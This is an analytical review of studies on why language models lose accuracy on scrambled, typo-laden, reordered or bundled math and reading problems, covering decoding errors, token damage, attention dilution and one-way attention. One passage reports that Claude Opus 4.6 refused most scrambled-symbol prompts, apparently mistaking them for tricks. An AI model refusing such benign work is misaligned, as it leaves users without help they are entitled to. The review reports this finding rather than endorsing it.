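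Accuracy fell by an average of 3% across the transformations for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 50% for the weaker open-weight models. Replacing terms had relatively little effect on any model's accuracy. The open-weight models did worst when the rule distorted the words or laid the text out in a pattern. Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on symbol interleaving and the rail fence.

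Golikov and colleagues conclude from these drops that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfit to standard text. They also say that these models cannot map isolated characters "back into a coherent internal causal graph", which is close to saying that the models cannot form a holistic representation from such text. This would be a striking result if the models had recovered the text and then failed to make sense of it.

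### How far a small error rate goes

To see how much of the drop decoding alone could explain, treat the task as two stages. Let $d$ be the chance that the model recovers the problem, and $s$ the chance that it solves the problem once it has recovered it. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx d \times s$$

Suppose the text has 300 characters and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, so that $d = p^{300}$. The chance of a perfect copy is about 74% at 99.9% accuracy per character and about 22% at 99.5%. A model that solves 80% of the original problems would then score about 59% on the scrambled ones in the first case and about 18% in the second, even though its mathematical ability is unchanged.

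The assumptions in this calculation don't all err in the same direction, but two of them make its estimate too low. It treats every character as essential, but a model that copies "triangle" as "traingle" will probably still recognise the word. If only 30 of the 300 characters matter, mostly digits and mathematical symbols, 99.5% accuracy per character gives an 86% chance of a usable copy. The calculation also ignores rereading, which can let a model with a long chain of thought catch some of its mistakes.

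However, the formula assumes independent errors, so it may underestimate how hard a long problem is to copy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) examines tasks in which a model repeats a simple deterministic step many times, and describes accuracy that falls exponentially with length or even faster. A constant error rate would produce an exponential fall. If the fall is faster, errors must become more frequent as the task gets longer.

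Finally, the calculation assumes that $s$ stays the same, so that a correctly decoded problem is as easy as one that was never scrambled. Golikov and colleagues would dispute this, because they think a model's earlier working interferes with its later working. The calculation shows only that a model could lose most of its accuracy through copying errors, even if its error rate per character is very low.

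Two of the transformations come close to a controlled comparison, because they put the same problems into the same kind of grid. Here is "FIND THE SUM" in both forms, with underscores for spaces:

```
Horizontal snake    Vertical snake
FIND                FTHM
EHT_                I_EU
_SUM                ND_S
```

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the horizontal version and 65% on the vertical one. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%.

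Golikov and colleagues attribute the difference to a left-to-right bias from training. They may well be right, but that bias would affect how a model reads a grid, and the mathematics is the same in both versions. Gemini could evidently solve nearly all of these problems. Under the two-stage model, reading 300 characters with about 99.86% accuracy per character would be enough to lower its score to 65%.

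A model reading text receives the grid as one long sequence of tokens, in which two letters that are neighbours in a column are a full row apart. To read down a column, the model has to count through the sequence, whereas a person can see the column at a glance. This is a sequential limitation of a sort, but it affects the recovery of the text, and we can infer little from it about whether the model relates the facts of the problem to each other afterwards.

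### Words in pieces

Several of the transformations break familiar tokens into fragments, which Golikov and colleagues give as one reason performance collapses on symbol interleaving and the rail fence. The best evidence on the effect of broken tokens comes from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of typing errors. They changed one word in ten, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent characters. For comparison, they also inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen the text but leave its tokens whole.

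The fillers barely affected accuracy. On GSM8K, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the clean problems, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with keyboard errors and 56.9% with swaps. The effect also depended on where the errors were. In a collection of problems with irrelevant sentences added, swaps in the relevant text lowered the scores of four open-weight models by 21 points on average, while swaps in an equally long irrelevant passage lowered them by 2.5 points.

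When Zhu and colleagues replaced the damaged tokens with the clean ones, accuracy recovered fully. As they acknowledge, this recovery was inevitable, because restoring every token gives the models the original problem. They infer that the models' reasoning is intact and that the damage is confined to the input. The result confirms that the models can solve the clean problem, but it does not show how well they reason when they have only partly recovered a damaged one.

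Some of the swaps changed the meaning of the problem, not just the spelling. For example, a swap can turn 48 into 84, and a model that correctly solves the altered problem is marked wrong. Among GSM8K problems that a model had solved in clean form, it went wrong on 77% when a swap affected a number and on 33% when none did. Part of the measured drop is therefore a scoring error.

This may also help to explain why, in the same study, Llama 3.3 70B did worse after swaps than after the kind of mistakes that scanning software makes, although the scanning mistakes broke up more tokens. The model scored 95% on clean GSM8K problems, 79% after swaps and at least 91% after scanning mistakes. Zhu and colleagues think the scanning mistakes leave fragments that the model knows from training. Another possibility is that a typical scanning mistake, such as a letter O in place of a zero, leaves the number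 recoverable. Each score is based on only 100 problems, but the comparison makes it unlikely that the number of broken tokens alone determines the drop.

This study also tested GPT-5.4. With high reasoning effort, the model lost an average of 14.7 points to keyboard errors and 8.7 to swaps. Without reasoning it lost less, 9.3 and 5.0 points, though the difference is tentative with 100 problems from each of four collections. Its average loss on the Robust Reasoning Benchmark was only 3%, even though those texts look far worse than a paragraph with a few typing errors. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different problems. A likely reason for the smaller loss is that the benchmark gives the model exact instructions for undoing the damage and destroys no information, whereas a swapped digit cannot be recovered. If so, a strong model's performance depends more on whether it can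 recover the text than on how strange the text looks.

### Refusals and unfinished answers

Claude Opus 4.6 stands out among the closed models with an average drop of 41.7%, but Golikov and colleagues say that this drop does not come from a failure of reasoning. They found that Claude had refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and the benchmark scores a refusal as a failure. A model that refused about four prompts in ten and solved the rest at its usual rate would show a drop of about this size. Golikov and colleagues suspect that Claude's safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to trick it, which is plausible but untested.

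Length limits make some of the other scores harder to interpret. The models could write at most 32,000 tokens per answer, and Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 on the rectangle problems and scored 0%. An average so close to the maximum suggests that many answers hit the limit. If the answers that finished averaged 15,000 tokens, for example, then about 70% of all answers must have hit it.

We can't tell how many of the cut-off answers would have been right with a higher token limit. Golikov and colleagues describe long, unproductive loops, which they call "cognitive thrashing", and a model caught in a loop might never finish. The limit also can't explain most of Qwen3's failures on the vertical snake, where it averaged about 13,000 tokens and got 1% right. With that average, at most about 40% of its answers can have reached the 32,000-token limit.

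The two versions of the paper also score unfinished answers differently. GPT-5.4 loses 3% in one version and 7% in the other, while Gemini 3.1 Pro loses 8% and 10%. The versions report Claude differently too, and its 41.7% drop comes from the version with the larger losses for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The scoring rule may not be the only reason the figures changed. But because a model's average drop can more than double between versions, small differences between the strongest models mean very little. The weaker open-weight models lose around half of their accuracy in both versions.

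### Failures with nothing to decode

The difficulty of decoding scrambled text cannot explain every reported drop in accuracy, because models sometimes fail on altered problems that are readable. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), which describes a competition in olympiad-style mathematics, lists several kinds of edit that preserve the answer. Some rename the variables, move the problem to a new setting or add an irrelevant detail. Others, written by experts, exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. On one problem, such expert edits cut the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b from 70% to 20%.

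Difficulty deciphering the text is unlikely to explain a 50-point drop when the text is legible. But the drop is for a single problem, from a table meant to show that the edits can make models fail, and an expert looking for edits that cause failure will find more of them than random rewording would. An edit that relies on an unstated convention may also test knowledge of that convention. Lacking that knowledge is a real weakness, but a different one from being unable to connect the parts of a problem.

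*Brittlebench* (2026) offers broader support for Golikov and colleagues. It evaluates the models' written reasoning as well as their final answers, and finds that the reasoning was judged significantly worse on perturbed prompts than on the originals. This could happen because the models depend on familiar text. It could also happen if a model misread the problem at the start and then reasoned sensibly from its misreading, since a judge who knows the real problem will find fault with most of what follows. To tell these explanations apart, a judge would have to assess the reasoning against the problem as the model understood it.

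### Several problems in one prompt

Scrambled problems test deciphering as well as mathematics, so Golikov and colleagues ran a second test without scrambling. They put several independent mathematics problems into a single prompt and had the model solve them in order. They measured accuracy on the last problem, and it fell in every open-weight model they tested this way, from 7 to 120 billion parameters.

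They call the cause *attention dilution*. The working for the earlier problems remains in the text, and they think it draws attention away from the problem at hand. To express this in terms of the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, let $E$ be the set of positions that belong to the earlier problems and their solutions. The share of its attention that token $i$ gives to them is

$$S_i = \sum_{j \in E} \alpha_{ij}$$

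since the weights for each token add up to 1. While the models worked on the last problem, this share was between 10% and 16.5%.

A 16.5% share for the earlier material suggests that attention is fairly well concentrated on the last problem. If three problems with their solutions came before the last one, all equally long, and a token halfway through the last solution spread its attention evenly over the text so far, about 86% would go to the earlier material.

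The share doesn't show that the earlier material caused the errors, either. We can split the result of attention into two parts,

$$a_i = (1 - S_i)\, c_i + S_i\, e_i$$

where $c_i$ is the weighted average of the vectors outside the earlier material, chiefly those of the current problem, and $e_i$ is the same for the earlier ones. With a share of 15%, the contribution of $c_i$ shrinks to 85% of what it would otherwise be, and some of $e_i$ comes in. The effect on the answer depends on what $e_i$ contains and on what the rest of the model does with it. It might be harmless, or even useful if an earlier problem called for a similar method.

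Zhu and colleagues found that attention shares can be misleading in their setting. In Llama 3.1 8B, damaged tokens drew a smaller share of attention in GSM8K problems than in a reading-comprehension test, yet the loss of accuracy on GSM8K was several times as large. When they made the model attend less to unusual tokens, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to another 31 points, presumably because it needed the fragments to work out what the text said. In three of four models, imposing the attention pattern from the clean text also made performance worse as long as the tokens themselves remained damaged. These results don't refute attention dilution, because an old, unrelated problem is less useful to a model than a misspelt word in the current one. But they show that a large share of attention on the "wrong" tokens is not necessarily what hurts performance.

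Another, simpler explanation for the drop is that models think less about each problem when they have more of them to do. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested seven open-weight models and Claude Opus 5. They chose tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts when each task was given alone, then combined 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them in one prompt without changing their wording. They measured the baseline with fresh runs, so selecting lucky successes does not explain the drop.

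Accuracy fell on every collection except two whose questions need very little reasoning. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on hard science questions when ten of them shared a prompt. The models also wrote much less about each task. If $T(k)$ is the number of thinking tokens that a model spends on a task in a prompt with $k$ tasks, then roughly

$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^{m}$$

with a median $m$ of −0.54. With ten tasks in the prompt, each gets only about 29% of the thinking that it would get alone. The models were not running out of space, since nearly all the responses stayed well within the limit.

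When tasks were grouped in one prompt, reasoning shortened by about the same proportion on all of them, but accuracy fell most on those that needed long reasoning. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they cut the reasoning short themselves, so the shorter reasoning is at least a plausible cause of the errors. They also avoided most of the harm by putting only the robust tasks into large groups, which saved 43% of the tokens on average and kept accuracy about the same as when tasks were solved one at a time. So the mere presence of other tasks in the prompt doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much on problems that can be solved with less reasoning.

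Attention dilution and shorter reasoning make different predictions about the first problem in a prompt. The model has no earlier working to draw its attention away from that problem, but if it reasons less about every problem, its accuracy on the first should fall too. Golikov and colleagues scored the last problem, where both explanations predict lower accuracy. Li and colleagues found that position had only a weak effect on the length of the reasoning. Within one model, much the same tasks failed regardless of their order or the other tasks in the prompt, with a correlation of 0.81 across prompts of different sizes. Shorter reasoning therefore looks like the better explanation for their results, and it may well account for a good part of the earlier ones.

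Neither mechanism has much to do with comprehending a problem as a whole, because the problems in these prompts are unrelated to each other, like the trivia questions in RIFT.

### Reading a problem and working out the answer

To solve even an unscrambled word problem, a model has to at least turn the story into mathematics and then do the mathematics. Calais, Franco and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems*, tried to find out which step gives models more trouble. They took 40 problems from GSM8K and 40 from the ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, and produced a second version of each that contained only the equations.

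In one ENEM problem, a subway sells blue and red tickets in booklets of nine. Two blue booklets and one red booklet cost 32.40 reais, and the price of a blue ticket minus that of a red one equals the price of a red ticket plus five cents. The task is to find the price of a red booklet. The equation version reads roughly "Solve 9r from 18b + 9r = 32.40 and b − r = r + 0.05". Both versions have the answer 6.30, but the second doesn't require translating the words into equations.

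Calais and colleagues tested 35 models, mostly small ones with up to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy on GSM8K was 52.0% for the stories and 70.5% for the equations, and on the ENEM 26.6% and 54.5%. They say that accuracy drops by a factor of 2 to 7 when a model has to handle the full story. Their averages imply a factor of about 1.4 on GSM8K and 2 on the ENEM, so the higher factors can only apply to particular questions or models.

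They also used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. They found two factors in each exam, which they interpret as text interpretation and equation solving. On the ENEM, 80% of the story versions were associated mainly with one factor and 85% of the equation versions with the other. But the second factor could also reflect difficulty. The few equation versions that fell under the "text" factor were much harder than the rest, with an average accuracy of 25% compared with 56%. On GSM8K, the easier stories grouped with the equations, and the harder stories alone made up the second factor. The two factors also correlate strongly, at 0.71 and 0.79. There is good evidence that stories are harder than equations, but weaker evidence that two separate abilities are involved.

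Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked models with 1 to 32 billion parameters either to write the right expression for a problem, without calculating it, or to calculate a given expression. For example, if Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, the first task is to write 12 × (50/60), and the second is to work out that this equals 10. Without a chain of thought, the models were better at finding the expression than at calculating it.

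The two studies are compatible, because language models find it hard to calculate in a single step and much easier when they write out the steps. A chain of thought raised accuracy by 58.7 points on calculation, but by only 17.6 points on finding an expression with numbers and 6.7 points on finding one with letters, in the four models that Cheng and colleagues tested with and without it. Calais and colleagues likewise found, on the ENEM, that prompts for step-by-step reasoning helped more with the equations than with the stories. So calculation is the main obstacle when a model has to answer at once, but more of the remaining errors come from reading the problem when it can write out its working.

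Cheng and colleagues warn that accuracy drops on altered problems may therefore reflect bad arithmetic more than bad reasoning. This is a fair point for models that answer without any working, but it is less convincing for the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, where the models wrote thousands of tokens and their arithmetic was mostly good enough on the original problems. Both studies' method of scoring each step separately is still useful here. A scrambled AIME problem requires decoding before reasoning and arithmetic, and the final answer alone does not allow separate scores for the three.

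### Demands that hide an ability

A child who fails a test may lack the ability it measures, or may have misunderstood the instructions, forgotten part of the question or blurted out the first answer that came to mind. Psychologists who study children have long had to separate these explanations, and they call the extra challenges *task demands*. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies the idea to language models. It informally defines a task demand as a feature of a test that creates challenges unrelated to the ability being measured. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into a story adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers only makes the arithmetic harder.

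Hu and Frank tested each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way. To measure how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, they either asked it what word comes next or read off the probability it gave to the right word, which doesn't require the model to understand a question about its own predictions. For analogies and trick questions, they compared letting the model write its own answer with checking which of several given answers it assigned the highest probability.

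The less demanding method generally produced better results. More importantly, the gap between the two methods tended to be larger in smaller models. Hu and Frank found this pattern in three of the four areas they tested, all but the trick questions, and across 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. These were base models that had not been trained further to follow instructions, and all are now old. The gap also depended on training. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points during its training, the less demanding method revealed its abilities earlier.

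On the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, strong models lose 3% to 10% of their accuracy, while weak ones lose half. Golikov and colleagues read this as a difference in how robustly the models reason. Hu and Frank's results suggest that we should expect such a pattern anyway, because a weaker model has less capacity to spare for decoding. An AIME problem already takes most of the capacity of a model like Nemotron-7B, which must also decode the rail fence text. The pattern fits both readings, so it is only weak evidence for either.

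Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on the ability being measured. Reading up and down the columns of a grid has nothing to do with competition mathematics, so failure on the vertical snake is poor evidence about a model's mathematical understanding. Sentence reversal is harder to classify, because every sentence is intact and readable, and working out how facts fit together in an awkward order is arguably part of understanding the problem. If a model copied the sentences correctly but still failed the problem, that would support Golikov and colleagues' interpretation much better than a score of zero on a rail fence would. An average over all 13 transformations mixes the two kinds of failure.

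## How much of the order effect comes from one-way attention?

One-way attention probably accounts for most of the loss from putting the passage last when a model has to answer a reading question immediately. The loss shrinks if the model can write out its reasoning first, to about 2 points in one strong model. The main evidence comes from Ok and Lee, who in January 2026 tested three explanations of the effect against each other. Their case is good, although some of their main numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. One-way attention also explains the effect only in combination with something the models have learned.

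### Why later text cannot change an earlier token

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector of every token. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. With one-way attention,

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Before the first layer, the vector for token $i$ encodes only the token and its position. The first layer adds information from tokens 1 to $i$. The second layer uses the first layer's outputs at those same positions, none of which contains anything about token $i+1$, and the same is true of every later layer. Extra layers therefore can't add information about later tokens. Running the model again wouldn't help either, because the vector for token $i$ is the same whatever follows it.

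Suppose a question asks what Nina forgot, and the options are her keys, her umbrella, her ticket and her phone. The passage says that she was halfway to the station when it began to rain, and she turned back. If the passage comes first, the vector for "umbrella" can encode how well an umbrella fits the story. If the passage comes last, that vector is the same whether the story is about rain or a locked door. Ok and Lee express this as

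$$I(h_O;\, C \mid Q, O) = 0$$

where $h_O$ stands for the vectors of the options, and $C$, $Q$ and $O$ for the passage, the question and the options. In words, to someone who already knows the question and the options, the options' vectors reveal nothing about the passage.

When the options come before the passage, their tokens cannot attend to it, but the final token, from which the model produces its answer, can still attend to everything. Ok and Lee argue that the model must therefore compare the options with the passage in that single step. One-way attention does not require this, because the passage's tokens can attend to the options before them. The vector for "rain" could encode that it favours the umbrella, and the final token could use that information. Whether a model does this depends on what it learned in training.

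### Three explanations of one gap

Ok and Lee used four sets of multiple-choice reading questions: SciQ (science), LogiQA (logic problems from the Chinese civil service exam), and RACE-M and RACE-H (English exams from Chinese middle and high schools). They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families. The models had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and all were small and fairly old by late 2026. They compared the probabilities of the letters A to D immediately after the prompt, so the models could not reason in writing before answering. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, a gap of 14.7 points. Without any passage, the models did about as well as with the passage last.

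A recall test fairly convincingly rules out the explanation that the order effect arises because the models forget the options while reading the passage. When asked to repeat an option, they got it right 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with the passage first.

Another possible explanation is that the models rarely saw the passage last in training. Ok and Lee reject this for two reasons. The gap was about the same in models with extra training to follow instructions (14.1 points) as in the versions without it (14.7), and five solved examples in the passage-last format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Neither result is strong evidence against this explanation. Both versions of a model share the same initial training on a huge body of text, in which a passage presumably tends to come before the questions about it, as in most exams. Five examples can show a model the format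 but can hardly offset that much training. For one model, Qwen3-0.6B, the examples did raise accuracy by 11 points, compared with a gap of 15. They might also have raised its score with the passage first, but the experiment did not measure this.

The third explanation is one-way attention. If it is right, the gap should disappear in models whose tokens can attend in both directions. Ok and Lee found a gap of 2.3 points in Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, which reads the prompt with two-way attention and then writes its answer one token at a time. The gap was 0.02 points in encoder-only models such as BERT, which use two-way attention throughout and fill in a blank.

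The second figure isn't evidence either way, because the encoder-only models couldn't do the task in either order. They scored between 21% and 24%, and guessing would give 25%. Flan-T5 is more informative, since its largest version scored 77.4% with the passage first and 76.0% with the passage last. But it also differs from the other models in its training.

A later revision of the paper includes a much closer comparison, between Dream and Qwen2.5-7B, one of the 21 one-way models. Dream is a diffusion model, which fills in a stretch of text over repeated passes and lets tokens attend in both directions within it. According to *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025), Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5-7B's weights. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 82% with the passage first and 65% with the passage last. The base version of Dream scored 77.6% and 78.0%, a little worse than Qwen in the first order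 and much better in the second. Dream's further training changed more than the direction of attention, so those other changes may explain part of the difference, but this comparison is the best evidence for the third explanation.

The revision also covers FalconMamba-7B, which processes text strictly from left to right but keeps a running summary of it instead of using attention. Its gap was more than 18 points. The order effect therefore seems to come from left-to-right processing in general, of which one-way attention is the usual form.

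### Cutting and restoring the connection

Ok and Lee also directly changed whether the options had access to the passage. They blocked the options from attending to the passage when it came first, and tried two ways of giving them access to it when it came last. The first was *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They copied the options' vectors from the passage-first run into the passage-last run of the same question. The second was to print the options again after the passage.

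Averages by model family, calculated from the results for individual models, show much that the overall averages hide. All figures are in percentage points.

| Family | Models | Gap between orders | Lost by blocking | Gained by patching | Gained by repeating options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 | 13.0 | 12.6 | −1.0 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 4 | 14.4 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 and 3 | 11 | 15.7 | 40.1 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
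| All | 21 | 14.7 | 26.8 | 6.0 | 8.2 |

Blocking cost 26.8 points on average, nearly twice the gap that it was meant to reproduce. The excess comes entirely from Qwen. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, fell from 97.8% to 24.5% on SciQ, although it scored 93.3% when the passage really did come last. Blocking must have damaged something else in these models besides the link between options and passage. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) reports a similar problem with the opposite change: lifting the restriction to earlier tokens in a finished model fails, because the resulting attention patterns are unlike those the model was trained with. In Llama and Gemma, blocking cost about as much as reversing the order, which is what the explanation predicts. These two families are better evidence for it than the larger average. (The text of the paper reports similar drops of 25 to 28 points for all three families, which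 does not match its own results for single models.)

Patching shows a different pattern, recovering 16.6 of the 18.1 points that Qwen3-4B lost to the order but not helping the Llama models on average. Even where patching works, it could simply be copying the answer, because once a model has read about the rain, its vector for "umbrella" may already encode that this is the right option. That would show where the model normally works out the answer, but not that it couldn't do so anywhere else.

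Repeating the options helped all three families and closed a little over half of the gap. The remaining gap could mean that one-way attention explains only part of the effect. But it could also arise because the first copy of the options is still in the prompt, or because a question that lists its options twice is unusual.

### Out of reach, or only far away?

One result fits one-way attention badly. When the passage comes last, none of the four options can attend to it, because they all precede it. Yet the gap was about 20 points when the correct answer was A, B or C, and only 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee note that D is closest to the passage, but closeness should make no difference if no option can attend to the passage. Perhaps the models favour D when they are unsure, or perhaps the final token makes less use of options that are further back, which would be an effect of distance.

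Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, favour distance as the explanation of a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. Such a model converts the image into hundreds of tokens, which separate the question from the answer when the question comes first. Four of the five open models did worse in this order, even though it lets the model use the question while processing the image. On NaturalBench, which gives credit only if the model answers every question in a related group correctly, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with it last. The order made almost no difference for the largest model, Gemma-3-27B.

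Internal measurements show that the early question did change how Qwen3-VL-8B encoded the image, with the encodings of some parts moving towards concepts in the question. But on problems that the model solved only with the question last, the answer token attended less than half as much to the question when the question came first. When Abhinandan and colleagues cut the direct connection from the answer token to the question, accuracy fell by 5.6 points with the question last and did not change with the question first.

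The model could still have received information about the question indirectly, through the image tokens. In the 250 pairs used for this test, accuracy was almost the same in both orders, so the test shows which connections the model used but not how much the wrong order lowers accuracy. Information from the question evidently did reach the image tokens, but the model often failed to benefit from it. One-way attention alone can't easily explain this, so the model must also have learned to look for the question near the end of the prompt.

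### Backward dependencies and reading twice

The same limit applies within a question. *Question Tokens Deserve More Attention* (Han, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls an earlier part of a question a *backward dependency* if it can be fully understood only with information from a later part. The paper reports that 92.58% of GSM8K questions contain at least one, with an average of about two.

GPT-4 solved 92.6% of GSM8K without any special prompt, which suggests that one-way attention does not make backward dependencies a serious obstacle. Even if all its mistakes were on questions with such dependencies, it solved about 92% of those questions. The dependencies are usually short, about five tokens on average, and the model can combine the information at later tokens.

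Han and colleagues also created harder cases by inserting corrections. In one problem, Carmen takes "15 minutes to finish a crossword puzzle (Revise: 10 minutes)", and two other numbers get similar corrections. Accuracy fell as the number of corrections rose. The corrections make earlier text depend on later text, but they also change the answer (from 116 minutes to 70 in Carmen's case), add more numbers, and don't explain that "Revise" means "replace". A version that put each correction before the number it corrects would have most of the same complications without making earlier text depend on later text. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from one-way attention.

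If order matters because early tokens can't attend to later ones, repeating the whole prompt should help, because every token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias tested this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), using seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in February and March 2025. When they asked the models not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. If repetition had no effect, about seven tests would show a significant difference by chance at the threshold they used, split between gains and losses.

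Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the doubled one gave no benefit, so the gain from repetition didn't come from the extra length. Repetition also helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it, as one-way attention predicts. The largest gain was on a task designed to favor the method, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, with the question at the end. Its accuracy rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. With repetition, the model has already seen the question when it reads the second copy of the names.

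The benefit of repetition can be small on ordinary benchmarks. In *PARTREP* by Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), full repetition raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on seven benchmarks from 66.9% to 68.5%, but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5% to 60.3%. Repeating only the 15% of tokens that were hardest to predict from the preceding text, and telling the model to pay attention to them, gave an average of 68.3%.

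Repetition may therefore work partly through emphasis. Han and colleagues found some support for this when they increased Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the question without repeating anything. Accuracy on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra problems, rose from 25.3% to 30.4%. The change did not let any token attend to later text, so an improvement after repetition does not by itself prove that one-way attention was the problem. The larger gains when the options come first are better evidence, because emphasis alone does not obviously explain them.

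### Writing before answering

A chain of thought should also reduce the order effect, since its tokens come after the whole prompt. When Ok and Lee asked the 21 small models to think step by step, the accuracy gap between the two orders fell from 14.7 to 7.5 points. But accuracy with the passage first also fell, from 69.3% to 58.1%, and a model that makes more mistakes in both orders tends to have a smaller gap anyway. The gap still fell as a share of passage-first accuracy, from 21% to 13%. The paper lists a limit of 16 output tokens for all experiments. If that limit applied to these runs, the models had room for about a sentence of reasoning.

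The result for Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger closed model, is clearer. Without its thinking mode, it scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with the passage last. With step-by-step reasoning, it scored 92.9% and 90.9%, so the gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.0 while accuracy rose in both orders. Even without reasoning, Gemini did 9 points better with the passage last than with no passage, so a model can make some use of a late passage, although the results for the small models might suggest otherwise.

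Repeating the prompt and reasoning step by step probably have overlapping benefits. When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, repeating the prompt gave 5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. They expected this, because a chain of thought often begins by restating the problem. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured such copying in seven reasoning models on long mathematics problems. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, between 20.0% and 43.7% of the three-word sequences in the models' reasoning also appeared in the prompt. Their reasoning therefore already repeats much of the prompt.

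This limits what tests of direct answers can show about the strongest models of late 2026. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, report that flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off. They also found that 29 open-weight models wrote long answers a third of the time when told to show no working. Ok and Lee avoided this problem with their 21 models by reading the probabilities of the four answer letters directly. This gives a cleaner measurement of the order effect, but under conditions less like those in which people now use the best models.

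Some order effects persist or even grow when models reason. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly models prefer an option because of its place in a list. Chain of thought increased the estimated bias in three of four models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and reversed and enlarged it in the fourth. These models could attend to both options while they reasoned, so missing information can't explain their preference for the first or last item, which is a reliance on position as a cue.

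### A limit and a habit

One-way attention limits when a model can combine two facts, but it does not force the model to take a sequential shortcut, which avoids combining them. The model can instead work out the answer after reading the last fact. Gemini 3 Flash came close to doing this on the reading questions once it could reason in writing.

Models with two-way attention can also be sensitive to order. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) changed the order of the output instead of the prompt, by telling models to state the answer before the reasoning. On GSM8K, this reduced the accuracy of the one-way model Qwen2.5-7B by about 67% of its usual level. The diffusion model Dream lost about 46%, although the order of the prompt had hardly mattered to it in the reading tests. LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, lost only about 4%. Both diffusion models have two-way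 attention, and Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited its sensitivity from the one-way model it was adapted from. LLaDA and Dream differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that sensitivity to order learned in training can persist after the one-way restriction is removed.

In the reading tests, the small models did about as well with the passage last as with no passage, probably because they chose whichever option sounded most plausible. One-way attention seems to help explain why they took this shortcut. But this result doesn't show that the models can't relate an option to a passage, since they did much better when the passage came first.

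The two explanations are more clearly rivals for shuffled rules. Widjaja and colleagues list sensitivity to the order of premises among the effects that researchers have linked to one-way attention. But the models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote out their proofs after reading every rule, so each token of a proof could attend to all the rules. One-way attention may still have left the early rules poorly encoded, but this doesn't particularly explain why the models invented facts, whereas a habit of using rules in the order given does.

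## How should an accuracy drop be measured before it is interpreted?

Following each problem through its original and altered versions, and repeating the unaltered prompt as a control, is much more informative than comparing average scores, which are not enough to interpret a drop. A model can change its answers to a third of the problems while its average barely moves, and many of those answers might have changed even if the experimenter had sent the same text twice. Several well-known drops look smaller or less certain when analyzed this way, though some persist.

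### What two averages leave out

Jiang and Zhai designed their test about people in a line for such comparisons. A program puts 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 1,024 people in a random order and describes it with one sentence for each pair of neighbours. It then writes a matched version, changing some sentences from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffling both the sentences and the list of names. The correct answer stays the same. The main experiment, from October 2026, used 200 such pairs at each of the nine sizes.

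Let $R$ be the share of pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly, $D$ the share in which it gets both wrong, and $U$ the share in which it gets exactly one right. Then

$$R + D + U = 1, \qquad \bar{A} = R + \frac{U}{2}, \qquad \iota = R + D$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the mean accuracy over the two versions, so a pair with one right answer counts as half. The *invariance* $\iota$ is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer twice. This includes pairs with two wrong answers, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer.

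GPT-5-mini got exactly one version right in 32.9% of the pairs, although its accuracy was similar on the originals (70.0%) and the matched versions (72.0%). With those two averages, the share of pairs with both versions right, $R$, could have been anywhere from 42% to 70%, and the share with exactly one right, $U$, anywhere from 58% down to 2%. The actual $R$ was 54.6%.

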